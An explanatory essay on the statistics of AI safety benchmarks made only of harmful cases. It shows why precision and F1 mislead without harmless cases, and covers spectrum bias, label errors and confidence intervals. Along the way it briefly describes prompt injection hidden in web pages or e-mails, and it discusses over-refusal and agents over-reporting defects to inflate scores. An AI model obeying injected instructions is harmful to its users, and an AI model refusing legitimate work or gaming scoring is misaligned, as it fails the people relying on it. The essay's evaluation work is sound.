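# Safety benchmarks with only positive cases: what recall shows without precision

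## What a test made only of positive cases can count

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases that researchers use to measure how an AI system handles danger. The system might have to block a scammer's text message, refuse a request for help with a crime, or report a security hole in a program. Many benchmarks contain only cases like these. They include no genuine texts from a bank, innocent requests, or secure programs, so they never test the system on a case where it would be wrong to block, refuse, or report.

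A test made only of positive cases produces a percentage that measures how many of the harmful cases the system catches, not how well it tells harmful cases from harmless ones. Most of the terms for describing this difference are familiar from medical testing, where a test can miss sick people or wrongly flag healthy ones, and you can't infer much about one error rate from the other.

Here, a *detector* is any system that gives the safety response, such as a classifier, a chat model that refuses or an agent that reports defects. A detector *flags* a case when it gives that response. A *safety-positive* case is one the detector should flag, and an *all-positive benchmark* contains only safety-positive cases.

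### Four boxes

Suppose a company tests a scam filter on 500 text messages, of which 100 are scams and 400 are ordinary. Each message falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is a scam and whether the filter flagged it.

| | Scam | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 380 true negatives (TN) |
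| Total | 100 | 400 |

*Recall*, also known as sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of scams the filter flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless messages it flags (20 of 400, or 5%). *Specificity* is one minus the FPR, or the share of harmless messages the filter doesn't flag (95%). Recall depends only on the scam column, while FPR and specificity depend only on the harmless column. Adding another thousand scams to the test would therefore improve the company's estimate of recall but not of the FPR.

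*Precision* is calculated along the top row instead, as the share of flagged messages that really are scams, 90 of 110, or about 82%. Because it uses both columns, it depends on *prevalence*, the share of truly positive cases in the pool, which here is 20%. In a benchmark, the builders choose the prevalence. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, contains 2,400 hazardous science questions and 600 harmless ones that use the same alarming vocabulary. A rule that flagged all 3,000 would have a precision of 80%, which would reflect only the proportions the builders chose. In a live service, prevalence depends on the traffic, and Bayes' rule combines it with recall and FPR to give the precision there.

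Most results tables also report accuracy and F1. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, which in the example is 470 of 500, or 94%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equal to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For the scam filter, F1 is 180/210, or 0.857.

### Deleting the harmless column

Now throw out the 400 ordinary messages and score the same filter on the 100 scams. Nothing about the filter has changed.

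| Measure | Formula | All 500 messages | 100 scams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 0/0, undefined |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 95% | 0/0, undefined |
| Prevalence | positives / all cases | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 81.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 94% | 90% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.857 | 0.947 |

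The FPR and the specificity disappear, which is at least honest. Precision is worse, because it survives as a number. With no harmless messages in the pool there is nothing to flag wrongly, so every flag is correct, and precision comes out at 100% for any detector that flags anything. A broken filter that catches one scam in a hundred has a precision of 100%. (A filter that flags nothing has no precision at all, since that too is 0/0.)

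On a benchmark with only positive cases, accuracy equals recall, because flagging a case is the only way to get it right. Precision is 1 whenever the system flags anything, because there are no negative cases to flag by mistake. F1 is the metric most likely to mislead. With precision at 1, it becomes 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, and this is never lower than R. A recall of 0.90 gives an F1 of 0.947, and a recall of 0.50, no better than flipping a coin, gives 0.667. Since F1 and recall can each be calculated from the other, a results table that lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for such a benchmark contains only one independent measurement.

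Software settings even determine whether the distortion raises or lowers the score. *Macro* F1 computes an F1 for each class and averages them. The scams-only test has no harmless cases for the filter to label correctly, and the filter wrongly labels ten scams as harmless, so the "harmless" class scores zero and the average falls to 0.474. A paper can therefore report the same 90 hits and 10 misses as an F1 of 0.947 or 0.474. Solanke (2026) found such inconsistency to be a general problem in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, where labels such as "accuracy" and "F1" often cover different positive classes, judges and ways of averaging.

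More careful measures do no better when every case is positive. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is exactly zero for every detector that misses at least one case, however high its recall. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case gets a higher risk score than a randomly drawn harmless one, so it can't be calculated without harmless cases.

Real results show the same shift. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service, Tuteliq Detect, on harmful messages and on harmless ones written to resemble them. For social engineering in English, the published rates correspond to 111 of 120 harmful cases flagged and 5 of 117 harmless ones. That gives a precision of 95.7%, an accuracy of 94.1% and an F1 of 0.941. Removing the 117 harmless cases also removes the 5 false positives, so precision rises to 100% and F1 to 0.961, while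 accuracy falls to 92.5%.

When a test has only positive cases, it is sensible to report recall without F1, and at least one leaderboard does so. HiveTrace, which ranks guardrail models (classifiers that screen a chatbot's traffic), computes F1 by default, but when every item in a dataset is unsafe, it reports only recall and the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall.

### Why no analysis of the same data recovers the false-positive rate

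One might hope that the missing rate is in the data somewhere and that a cleverer method would get it out. It isn't. Write R for the detector's recall and f for its FPR, and suppose it flags k of n independent safety-positive cases. The probability of that result is proportional to

R^k × (1 − R)^(n − k)

and f does not appear in it. A detector that never bothers a harmless user and a detector that flags every one of them make the observed result exactly equally probable, as long as they share the same R. The data therefore rule out no value of f between 0 and 1. A Bayesian who starts with an opinion about f, held separately from any opinion about R, finishes with the same opinion. An analyst who believes that high recall usually comes with many false alarms can get an estimate of f out of the calculation, but the estimate comes from the belief. Collecting more safety-positive cases narrows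 the uncertainty about R and leaves f where it was.

A test made only of positive cases can give an excellent detector and a useless one the same score. Suppose one detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, while another ignores its input and flags 90% of cases at random. On 1,000 safety-positive cases, both have an expected score of 900. The random detector's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and it exceeds 900 about half the time. On 1,000 harmless cases, the excellent detector flags about one and the random detector flags about 900. A baseline that answers "unsafe" to every case scores 1,000 out of 1,000 on the positive cases and outranks both.

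An analyst could detect a rule that flags cases at random, because its misses fall evenly over easy and hard cases and change when the test is run again. Stable, patterned misses are evidence that a detector responds to something in its input, but not necessarily to harm. A filter that flags every message mentioning money would also have such misses, and at a bank it would flag many harmless messages from customers.

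Richer output has the same limitation. Many classifiers also return a risk score between 0 and 1, and a test made only of scams shows how those scores are distributed on scams. The scores on ordinary messages could be much lower or about the same. An agent's written reasons for flagging are more suggestive, since a reader can judge whether they identify something harmful, but they too cover only harmful cases. Evidence of how the detector handles harmless cases has to come from outside the test.

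### Classifiers, refusing models and agents that look for defects

When a content classifier is tested only on positive cases, the surrounding numbers can hide what the test leaves out. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) presents COVA-X, a set of 10,985 artificial conversations between a scammer and an elderly victim. (Smishing is phishing by text message.) The conversations cover eight kinds of scam, from romance fraud to fake kidnappings, and include no harmless exchanges. Tuzhykov points out that a set of harmful conversations alone cannot measure false positives.

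The paper on COVA-X correctly reports accuracy, precision and F1 for classifiers that predict whether the victim of each scam complied, partly complied or rejected the approach. The best classifier, Longformer, reaches 79.71% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.7786. The 1,099 test conversations contain 166, 429 and 504 of these outcomes, respectively, so precision is meaningful for each class. The test did not measure whether the classifiers can tell scams from ordinary conversation, though a reader who sees "smishing detection" in the paper's title could easily take 79.71% accuracy to mean that the model does so four times in five. Every test conversation is a scam, so a rule that always answers yes to "is this a scam?" would get all 1,099 right.

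Tests of chat models that refuse harmful requests use different terms. The safety response is a refusal, and a false positive is an *over-refusal* (turning down a legitimate request). Papers tend to report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attacks that succeed. If any response other than a refusal counts as a success, this rate is one minus recall, so a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero.

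That identity holds only under that counting rule, and many benchmarks use another. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave models with access to tools a set of explicitly malicious jobs, such as ordering a forged passport, and scored how much of each job the model completed. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests. By the simple rule its attack success rate would be 98.9%, but its harm score was 82.2%, because it failed or only partly completed some of the jobs it accepted. GPT-4o mini refused 22% and scored 62.5%, where the simple rule would give 78%. Solanke lists other rules, such as counting each attack strategy once or grading the severity of the result. So a low attack success rate can mean that the model declined, or that it tried and failed. WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, calls the second case "security by incompetence".

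This problem is especially clear in tests of *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads while doing an innocent job for its user. The agent passes if it does not carry out the hidden instruction, even if it does nothing at all. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on 50 cases from one such test, InjecAgent, and ten of them had an attack success rate of zero. That is good news, but a program that shuts down whenever it receives input would get the same score.

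Agents that search for defects complicate scoring because one case can produce many flags. Suppose a program has a single planted security hole, and an agent reports it along with six others that do not exist. If the scorer checks only whether the planted hole is on the list, the agent gets full marks, and an agent that reports every fault it can think of will also score very well. AuditBench, which Solanke describes as a test of investigator agents that look for hidden behaviours in other models, also rewards over-reporting if its scoring credits a correct guess and ignores the rest.

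But if someone checks the reports one by one, the wrong ones can be counted, and precision becomes meaningful again even though every program in the test was defective. The FPR still can't be calculated, because that would need a count of all the places where the agent could have reported a fault and rightly did not. The two measures are easily confused. ToolEmu, for example, is a test that uses one language model to imitate an agent's tools and another to spot failures. Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures it identified were real risks. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a "false positive rate", but it is a share of the reported failures, which makes it one minus precision, not the FPR. In the scam example the corresponding figures are 18% and 5%, so using one in place of the other would give a badly wrong estimate of how often the filter bothers innocent people.

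### The mirror case

A test can also consist only of harmless cases. Collections of innocent requests that sound dangerous, which researchers use to measure over-refusal, often have this form. Such a test gives the FPR and the specificity (the true-negative rate) but leaves recall undefined. Precision is zero for any detector that flags anything, accuracy equals specificity, and no detector can beat a rule that never flags. HiveTrace reports the FPR and the true-negative rate for sets where every item is safe.

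Recall uses only harmful cases and FPR only safe ones, so a builder can measure them on two separate sets, provided the same version of the detector runs on both with the same settings. HiveTrace does this, measuring missed harm on a harmful split and false alarms on a safe one. Precision cannot be measured this simply, because it would also depend on the relative sizes of the two sets.

### How common such tests are

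The best available count, by Li and colleagues, covers 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether language-model agents behave safely. They sorted the benchmarks by how each handles the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and coded 24 (60%) as "safety-only". Twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one, MobileSafetyBench, tests for over-refusal directly. They conclude that most of these benchmarks cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

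The "safety-only" code means that a benchmark measures unsafe behaviour and reports no measure of performance on benign work. The dataset may still contain benign tasks, so the 60% figure does not show that 60% of agent benchmarks are all-positive. AgentHarm is coded safety-only, yet it has a benign counterpart for every harmful task. The counterpart of the forged passport task has the agent find the official consular website and report a lost passport by e-mail. The AgentHarm paper uses the benign tasks to measure how capable a model is when it has no reason to refuse, and it notes that models almost never refused them. That is a false-positive rate close to zero, although the paper does not describe it that way. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) later used both halves together, taking 101 matched pairs of benign and harmful requests from AgentHarm.

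The near-zero rate calls for some caution because AgentHarm deliberately worded its benign tasks so that models would be unlikely to refuse them. A model could accept all of them and still refuse a legitimate request that sounds worse. But the tasks are still harmless cases, so it is worth looking through the dataset of a "safety-only" benchmark before concluding that it contains no such cases.

The code can also err in the other direction. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to hit a performance target, is coded as reporting safety and usefulness separately because it records task completion alongside misconduct. But all 40 of its scenarios put the agent under pressure to break a rule. Task completion is useful because it penalises an agent that refuses to work, but it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms on ordinary jobs, and an agent can fail to finish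 a job for reasons unrelated to caution. The share of agent benchmarks with no harmless cases may therefore be somewhat above or below 60%, and finding the exact figure would require inspecting all 40 datasets.

AgentHarm includes benign tasks, but when Li and colleagues ran it to compare models, they drew 50 harmful tasks and no benign ones. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus tied for safest, each with an unsafe score of 0.04, though the benign tasks might have shown a difference between them.

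## Choosing the positive cases and estimating recall

Most errors in recall arise before the builder divides catches by cases, when deciding what makes a case positive, what counts as one case and what counts as a catch. It is best to write these decisions down before running any detector, because a builder who has seen the results can move the score several points by settling a few doubtful cases one way or the other.

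### Fixing the rule, the unit and the catch

Whether a case is positive depends on the rule used to label it. Annotators might apply a written policy, a platform might supply its past moderation decisions, or the benchmark's builder might label a program as insecure after planting a security hole in it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of guardrail models, describes safety policies as inconsistent both across public datasets and across guard models. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "Controversial", for content whose classification reasonably depends on context or policy. A benchmark with a strict rule counts more of this borderline content as positive, so the same detector will usually have lower recall on that benchmark.

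*Safety-Flag* (2026) converts the labels of seven benchmarks to "flag" or "do not flag" by a fixed rule, and audits the conversion on 150 items. It does not merge the benchmarks into one safety policy, which seems right because a pooled recall would average over seven different ideas of what is harmful. Many benchmarks define harm only vaguely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

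The unit matters as much as the rule. A benchmark can count single prompts, whole conversations, agent runs or individual defects. *ATBench* (2026), for example, labels entire trajectories, the records of what an agent did from start to finish. Suppose a scam conversation contains ten harmful messages, and a filter catches each one with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. Recall per message is 30%. Recall per conversation, if one flag is enough, is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Both figures are correct, and a reader who doesn't know the unit can't tell whether the filter is poor or excellent. (In practice the messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the second figure would be lower.)

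The builder must then define what counts as a catch. A flag on the tenth message does little good if the victim sent the money after the sixth. A chat model might open with a warning and then answer the harmful question anyway. Another language model usually classifies such replies. Two versions of the same test can differ greatly, as with HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a data page from a Stanford lab, the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and grades replies with a classifier based on Llama 2 13B. The HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request directly and uses its own classifier. A model's score on one version doesn't indicate its score on the other, though a results table might label both "HarmBench".

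### Which population the cases stand for

A detector that catches 90 of a benchmark's 100 harmful prompts has 90% recall on those prompts, but people usually want to know how well it catches harmful requests in general, or at least requests like these. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider set of similar questions. It recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating, because the two need different calculations and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

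Positive cases are hard to collect by randomly sampling all content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that two of its authors judged 2.7% of randomly drawn posts from the social network Bluesky unsafe. At that rate, finding 100 positive cases would require reading about 3,700 posts. Starting from posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already labelled requires much less reading, because the annotators judged 83.7% of those unsafe.

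A sample of posts that a moderation system has already labelled represents only the harmful posts that the system caught. In a pool that the researchers call near-moderated, annotators judged 34.6% of posts unsafe although Bluesky had not labelled them. A benchmark built from labelled posts would exclude these. Bluesky's own system would therefore have 100% recall on it, and any detector that works similarly would also score well.

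Cases that experts write, or that a language model generates from a list of topics, represent only what the writers thought of. Using them can be reasonable when real examples are rare or dangerous to collect. The builder should then describe the population as, for example, "requests for help with phishing, written in English by security researchers", not as harmful requests generally.

Keeping only the most informative cases works well for ranking models, but the raw score on such a subset would be a misleading estimate of recall. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the Anthropic Red Team items safely, so most of those items do little to separate the models. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and how sharply it separates safer models from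 less safe ones. Using this model to select items, they reproduced full-benchmark rankings at a correlation above 0.90 and cut evaluation costs by at least 80% wherever that level of agreement was attainable. The selection discards items that nearly every model handles the same way. Requests that every model refuses don't help rank the models, but they should count toward recall if people really send them.

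### How the mix moves the average

Recall over a mixed set is a weighted average of the recall on each type of case, and the builder chooses the weights. Take the scam filter that caught 90 of 100 scams. Suppose 80 of them were crude mass mailings, of which it caught 76 (95%), and 20 were messages tailored to the victim, of which it caught 14 (70%). Then

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

If tailored messages made up 80% of the scams instead, the same filter would have a recall of

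0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 75%

If the builder published recall by type, readers can calculate the second number without rerunning the test. They can weight the two recall figures to match the mix of cases they face, and the result will always lie between 70% and 95%. They can't work out the result or its range from the single figure of 90%.

Recall often differs between types by more than this. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports fairly high recall in most categories, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught only about 45% of identity attacks. On another dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 35% of graphic violence, and Gemini caught 38% of harassment.

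To weight failures realistically, Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a large set of risky requests, and multiplied each model's failure rate in a category by that category's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They write that this preserves the ranking of models, but that is guaranteed only within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. The ranking by total across categories can change, as two models from 2024 illustrate.

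| Category | Frequency in WildChat | Claude 3 Opus, refusal rate | Llama 3 Instruct (8B), refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Average, equal weights | | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 71.1% | 80.2% |

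The averages are calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix. A table in the main text swaps the sexual-content and violence rates for another model, Claude 3 Haiku. Claude refuses more in three of the four categories, but its average is nine points lower when sexual content carries 86% of the weight.

Weights other than frequency are also defensible. A company might care far more about one accepted request for extremist material than about many for erotica. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a random sample of any company's customers, and category counts from chat logs may follow different labeling rules from the benchmark's. Weighting categories equally is still a choice, though usually not a deliberate one.

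### Spectrum bias

Some cases within a category are much easier to catch than others. In medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that clinical studies can misrepresent how a diagnostic test will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. This error became known as *spectrum bias*.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity (recall) can differ between groups of patients. Doctors diagnose many diseases by drawing a line on a continuum, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Because every measurement has some error, a patient just above the line may test negative, while a patient far above it will still test positive. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the sick people in the study lie close to the line. In the paper's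 hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% among patients from a hospital clinic and 72% in the general population.

In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) show how the recall of a single test can change with the people chosen and the definition of a true case. They imagine a tongue swab that detects tuberculosis whenever the bacteria in a person's airways exceed a certain level. Using estimates informed by real studies, they calculate that, of the people with positive sputum cultures, the swab would detect 33% overall, 55% of those with a cough, and 68% of those who seek care for their symptoms. The percentage rises because sicker people carry more bacteria. If a less sensitive molecular test replaces the culture as the definition of a true case, the 68% becomes 80%.

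Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, compared COVID antibody tests on 856 blood samples from a population study in Germany. They then removed 241 samples with intermediate values on the reference test, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives. The sensitivity of the four main tests rose by 2 to nearly 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. The inflated figures closely matched those the manufacturers had published.

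Builders of safety benchmarks do something similar when they discard every case annotators disagreed on. Clean labels are useful, but the discarded cases are probably also the hardest for detectors. How obvious a case is can also depend on features the builder didn't think to vary. For example, Tuteliq Detect, the service Tuzhykov tested, had a recall of 95.1% or 63.6% depending on who was speaking.

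The bias can also run in the other direction. A set of jailbreaks collected because they defeated earlier models is harder than ordinary traffic, so recall on it will probably understate recall on the clumsy requests most people send. In both situations, it helps to tag each case by how explicit or disguised it is and report recall for each tag. The tags have to be assigned before the results are known, because if "hard" just means "the detector missed it", recall on hard cases is zero by definition.

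### When some of the positives are harmless

So far every case in the set has deserved its label. Suppose now that a share m of the "positives" is really harmless. Of n cases, (1 − m)n are harmful, and the detector flags a fraction R of them, where R is its true recall. The other mn cases are harmless, and it flags some fraction F of those. Adding the flags and dividing by n gives the expected score:

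observed score = (1 − m)R + mF

With m = 10%, four detectors would score as follows.

| Detector | True recall (R) | Flag rate on the mislabelled cases (F) | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves harmless cases alone | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Flags all the mislabelled cases | 80% | 100% | 82% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two detectors are equally good at catching harm, but the one that over-flags scores ten points higher. A perfect detector can't score above 90%, and a detector can exceed that only by flagging harmless cases. If a builder knows that m is 10% and a detector scores 95%, then F must be at least 50%, since even perfect recall contributes only 90 points. Mislabelled cases therefore provide a little information about false alarms, because they are harmless cases in a set meant to be all positive. They are an odd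 sample of harmless cases, however, so F is weak evidence of how the detector treats ordinary ones.

Cases often get a wrong "harmful" label because they look harmful, which makes the problem worse. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives examples from the dataset BeaverTails, where annotators labelled factual, helpful replies unsafe because the topic was sensitive. A detector that reacts to alarming words will flag the same replies, so F is likely to be high for the detectors that over-flag elsewhere.

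A mislabelled share of 10% or more is realistic. If a builder had treated every post that Bluesky moderated as a positive, m would have been about 16% by the annotators' judgement, and a detector with a true recall of 80% could have scored from 67% to 83%. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators relabelled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and agreed with the original labels on 72.5% of them. They moved 12.3% from harmful to safe and 15.2% from safe to harmful. These three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the prompts. The error rate among the original positives would then be higher than 12.3%, and about 25% if half the prompts had been labelled harmful. New annotators can be wrong too. Experts also sometimes dispute whether a case is positive, as with some of the flaws in EVMbench, a test of agents that search blockchain programs for vulnerabilities.

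A careful audit can make the problem manageable. Five reviewers checked every trajectory in ATBench before its release and changed only five verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe. For a large set, checking a random sample of the positives is enough to estimate m, ideally with reviewers who don't know how any detector classified the cases.

A label audit has to cover catches as well as misses. Researchers naturally start with the misses, because those look like errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail classifier, traces a substantial share of its apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. But if a benchmark builder removes harmless cases only from the misses, the results are corrected unevenly. The first detector in the table gets its correct recall of 80%, because all its mislabelled cases were among the misses. The second keeps its inflated 82%, because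 it flagged all the mislabelled cases and the audit didn't check them.

### How precise the estimate is

The usual 95% interval for sampling error in recall doesn't work well for small tests. It is calculated as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed recall and n is the number of cases, so a recall of 90 out of 100 gives an interval of 84% to 96%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores and found that, at 100 questions, these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. At a perfect score, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, so a detector that catches five cases out of five would appear to have a recall of exactly 100%.

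Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100 it runs from about 83% to 94%. For 100 out of 100 it runs from 96% to 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also settled on the Wilson interval for a single proportion after simulating tests of 15 to 100 cases. He strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, for sets of fewer than 100.

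Recall by type has much wider intervals because each type has fewer cases. The filter caught 14 of 20 tailored scams, which gives a Wilson interval of 48% to 85%. The reweighted recall of 75% puts four-fifths of its weight on those 20 messages, so its margin of error is roughly 16 points, compared with about 6 for the original 90%. A builder who expects readers to reweight should oversample the rare types.

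When a detector misses none of n independent positive cases, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its miss rate, with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n. The bound is about 1% for 300 cases but about 10% for 30. To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, a builder would need about 3,000 cases without a miss.

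All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from the population, and they often aren't. If someone writes 20 seed prompts and has a model produce 15 variants of each, the file has 300 rows, but a detector that recognises one variant will probably recognise the others from the same seed. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variants per seed and ρ measures how alike the results within a seed are, from 0 to 1. With k = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 rows count as about 38 independent cases. If ρ is 1, they count as 20, and the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score is about 14% instead of 1%. Similarly, applying HarmBench's 16 attack methods to 400 requests could produce 6,400 attempts without adding any new requests.

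Accounting for clustering can make intervals much wider in real data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in strategic games, ran repeated trials that shared a prompt, a history and a game. When it resampled whole groups of trials, the intervals for individual models widened by a median factor of 4.1, and the interval for the pooled estimate widened by a factor of 7.6. Bowyer and colleagues say that even the standard correction for clustering gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few seeds. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates a separate success rate for each cluster.

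Running the same 100 prompts five times is not equivalent to running 500 different prompts, because repetition reduces the noise from a model that answers the same prompt differently each time, but not the sampling error from the choice of prompts. It is sensible to average the runs for each case and then average over the cases. NIST recommends separating the variation between questions from the variation within them, and this matters in practice for safety. Suppose a detector has 80% recall. If it always catches the same 80% of cases and always misses the rest, someone with one of the caught requests can retry forever without success. If it instead has an 80% chance of catching any case on each attempt, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once.

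When the grader is a language model, it adds its own errors. Researchers often check it against human labels on a small sample, report high agreement, and then treat its grades as if a person had assigned them. Arawjo found that statistical tests on uncorrected grades produced spurious findings even when agreement was high. On rating scales, the risk was worst at agreement levels of about 0.80 to 0.90, conventionally called "almost perfect". On yes-or-no labels, high agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. He recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human labels to estimate the grader's bias and subtract it. For example, if the grader counts 450 of 500 replies as refusals, its estimate is 90%. People then label a random 50 of the 500 replies and find 42 refusals where the grader had counted 45. The simplest version of the method subtracts this six-point excess from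 the grader's estimate, leaving 84%. The confidence interval also has to reflect that the correction is based on only 50 labels.

Two detectors are easier to compare when both are run on the same cases, because only the cases where they disagree bear on which is better. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 cases and detector B catches 82. Their separate intervals overlap (83% to 94% and 73% to 88%). This overlap doesn't make the result a tie, since the intervals don't account for which cases both detectors caught or both missed.

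| | A caught, B missed | B caught, A missed | p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 to 15 points |
| Many disagreements | 18 | 10 | 0.14 | −3 to 18 points |

Both rows have the same totals, 90 and 82, but the first is fairly good evidence that A has higher recall, while the second is weak evidence. The p-values come from McNemar's mid-p test, which measures how surprising the split would be if each disagreement were a coin flip. The intervals come from a method by Bonett and Price. Arawjo recommends both for small paired tests. In his simulations, the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed for pairs. Readers can't make this comparison from the two totals alone, so it is worth publishing the result for every case.

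### What published benchmarks report

Most benchmark papers do none of this. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 of them in which only 16% reported any statistics. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 (94%) acknowledge uncertainty in some form, but typically in a disclaimer. Benchmark builders who address it mostly work on the reliability of graders and annotators, through voting or measures of agreement. Some report confidence intervals, and a few repeat their runs or vary the wording of prompts. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts, which come from manual coding, as indicative.

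They also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) score each case as pass or fail and use the resulting rate as their main or only measure. This counts a leaked synthesis route for a nerve agent and a rude joke as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Recall requires binary scoring, but a benchmark that scores this way needs either cases of similar severity or separate results for each level.

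Yu and colleagues object more sharply that benchmarks present these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, and would prefer "observed frequency" or "sample proportion". The distinction matters because a recall of 90% means a 10% chance of missing the next harmful request only if that request is a random draw from the same population as the test cases. People who want harmful output instead try different wordings until one works and then share it, so a wording that made up one case in a thousand on the benchmark can make up most of the harmful traffic a week later.

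## Checking whether high recall reflects real discrimination

A detector *discriminates* if it flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones. The easiest check is to include a *constant baseline* in the results table, which is a rule that gives every case the same answer. On an all-positive benchmark, "always flag" scores 100% and "never flag" scores 0%, which shows that a high score doesn't require discrimination.

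The baseline is also worth including when a benchmark does contain harmless cases, because some popular metrics still give "always flag" a respectable score.

### What a constant rule scores

Let p be the prevalence. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, because a share p of its flags are correct. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity. Any rule that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Always flagging gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, and never flagging gives the reverse. Flagging a random share q of cases gives an expected recall of q and an expected specificity of 1 − q, which also average to 0.5.

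| Prevalence | Accuracy of "always flag" | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.182 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | undefined |

The 80% row matches the share of positive cases in SciHazard, where a detector would need an F1 above 0.889 to beat a rule that flags every case.

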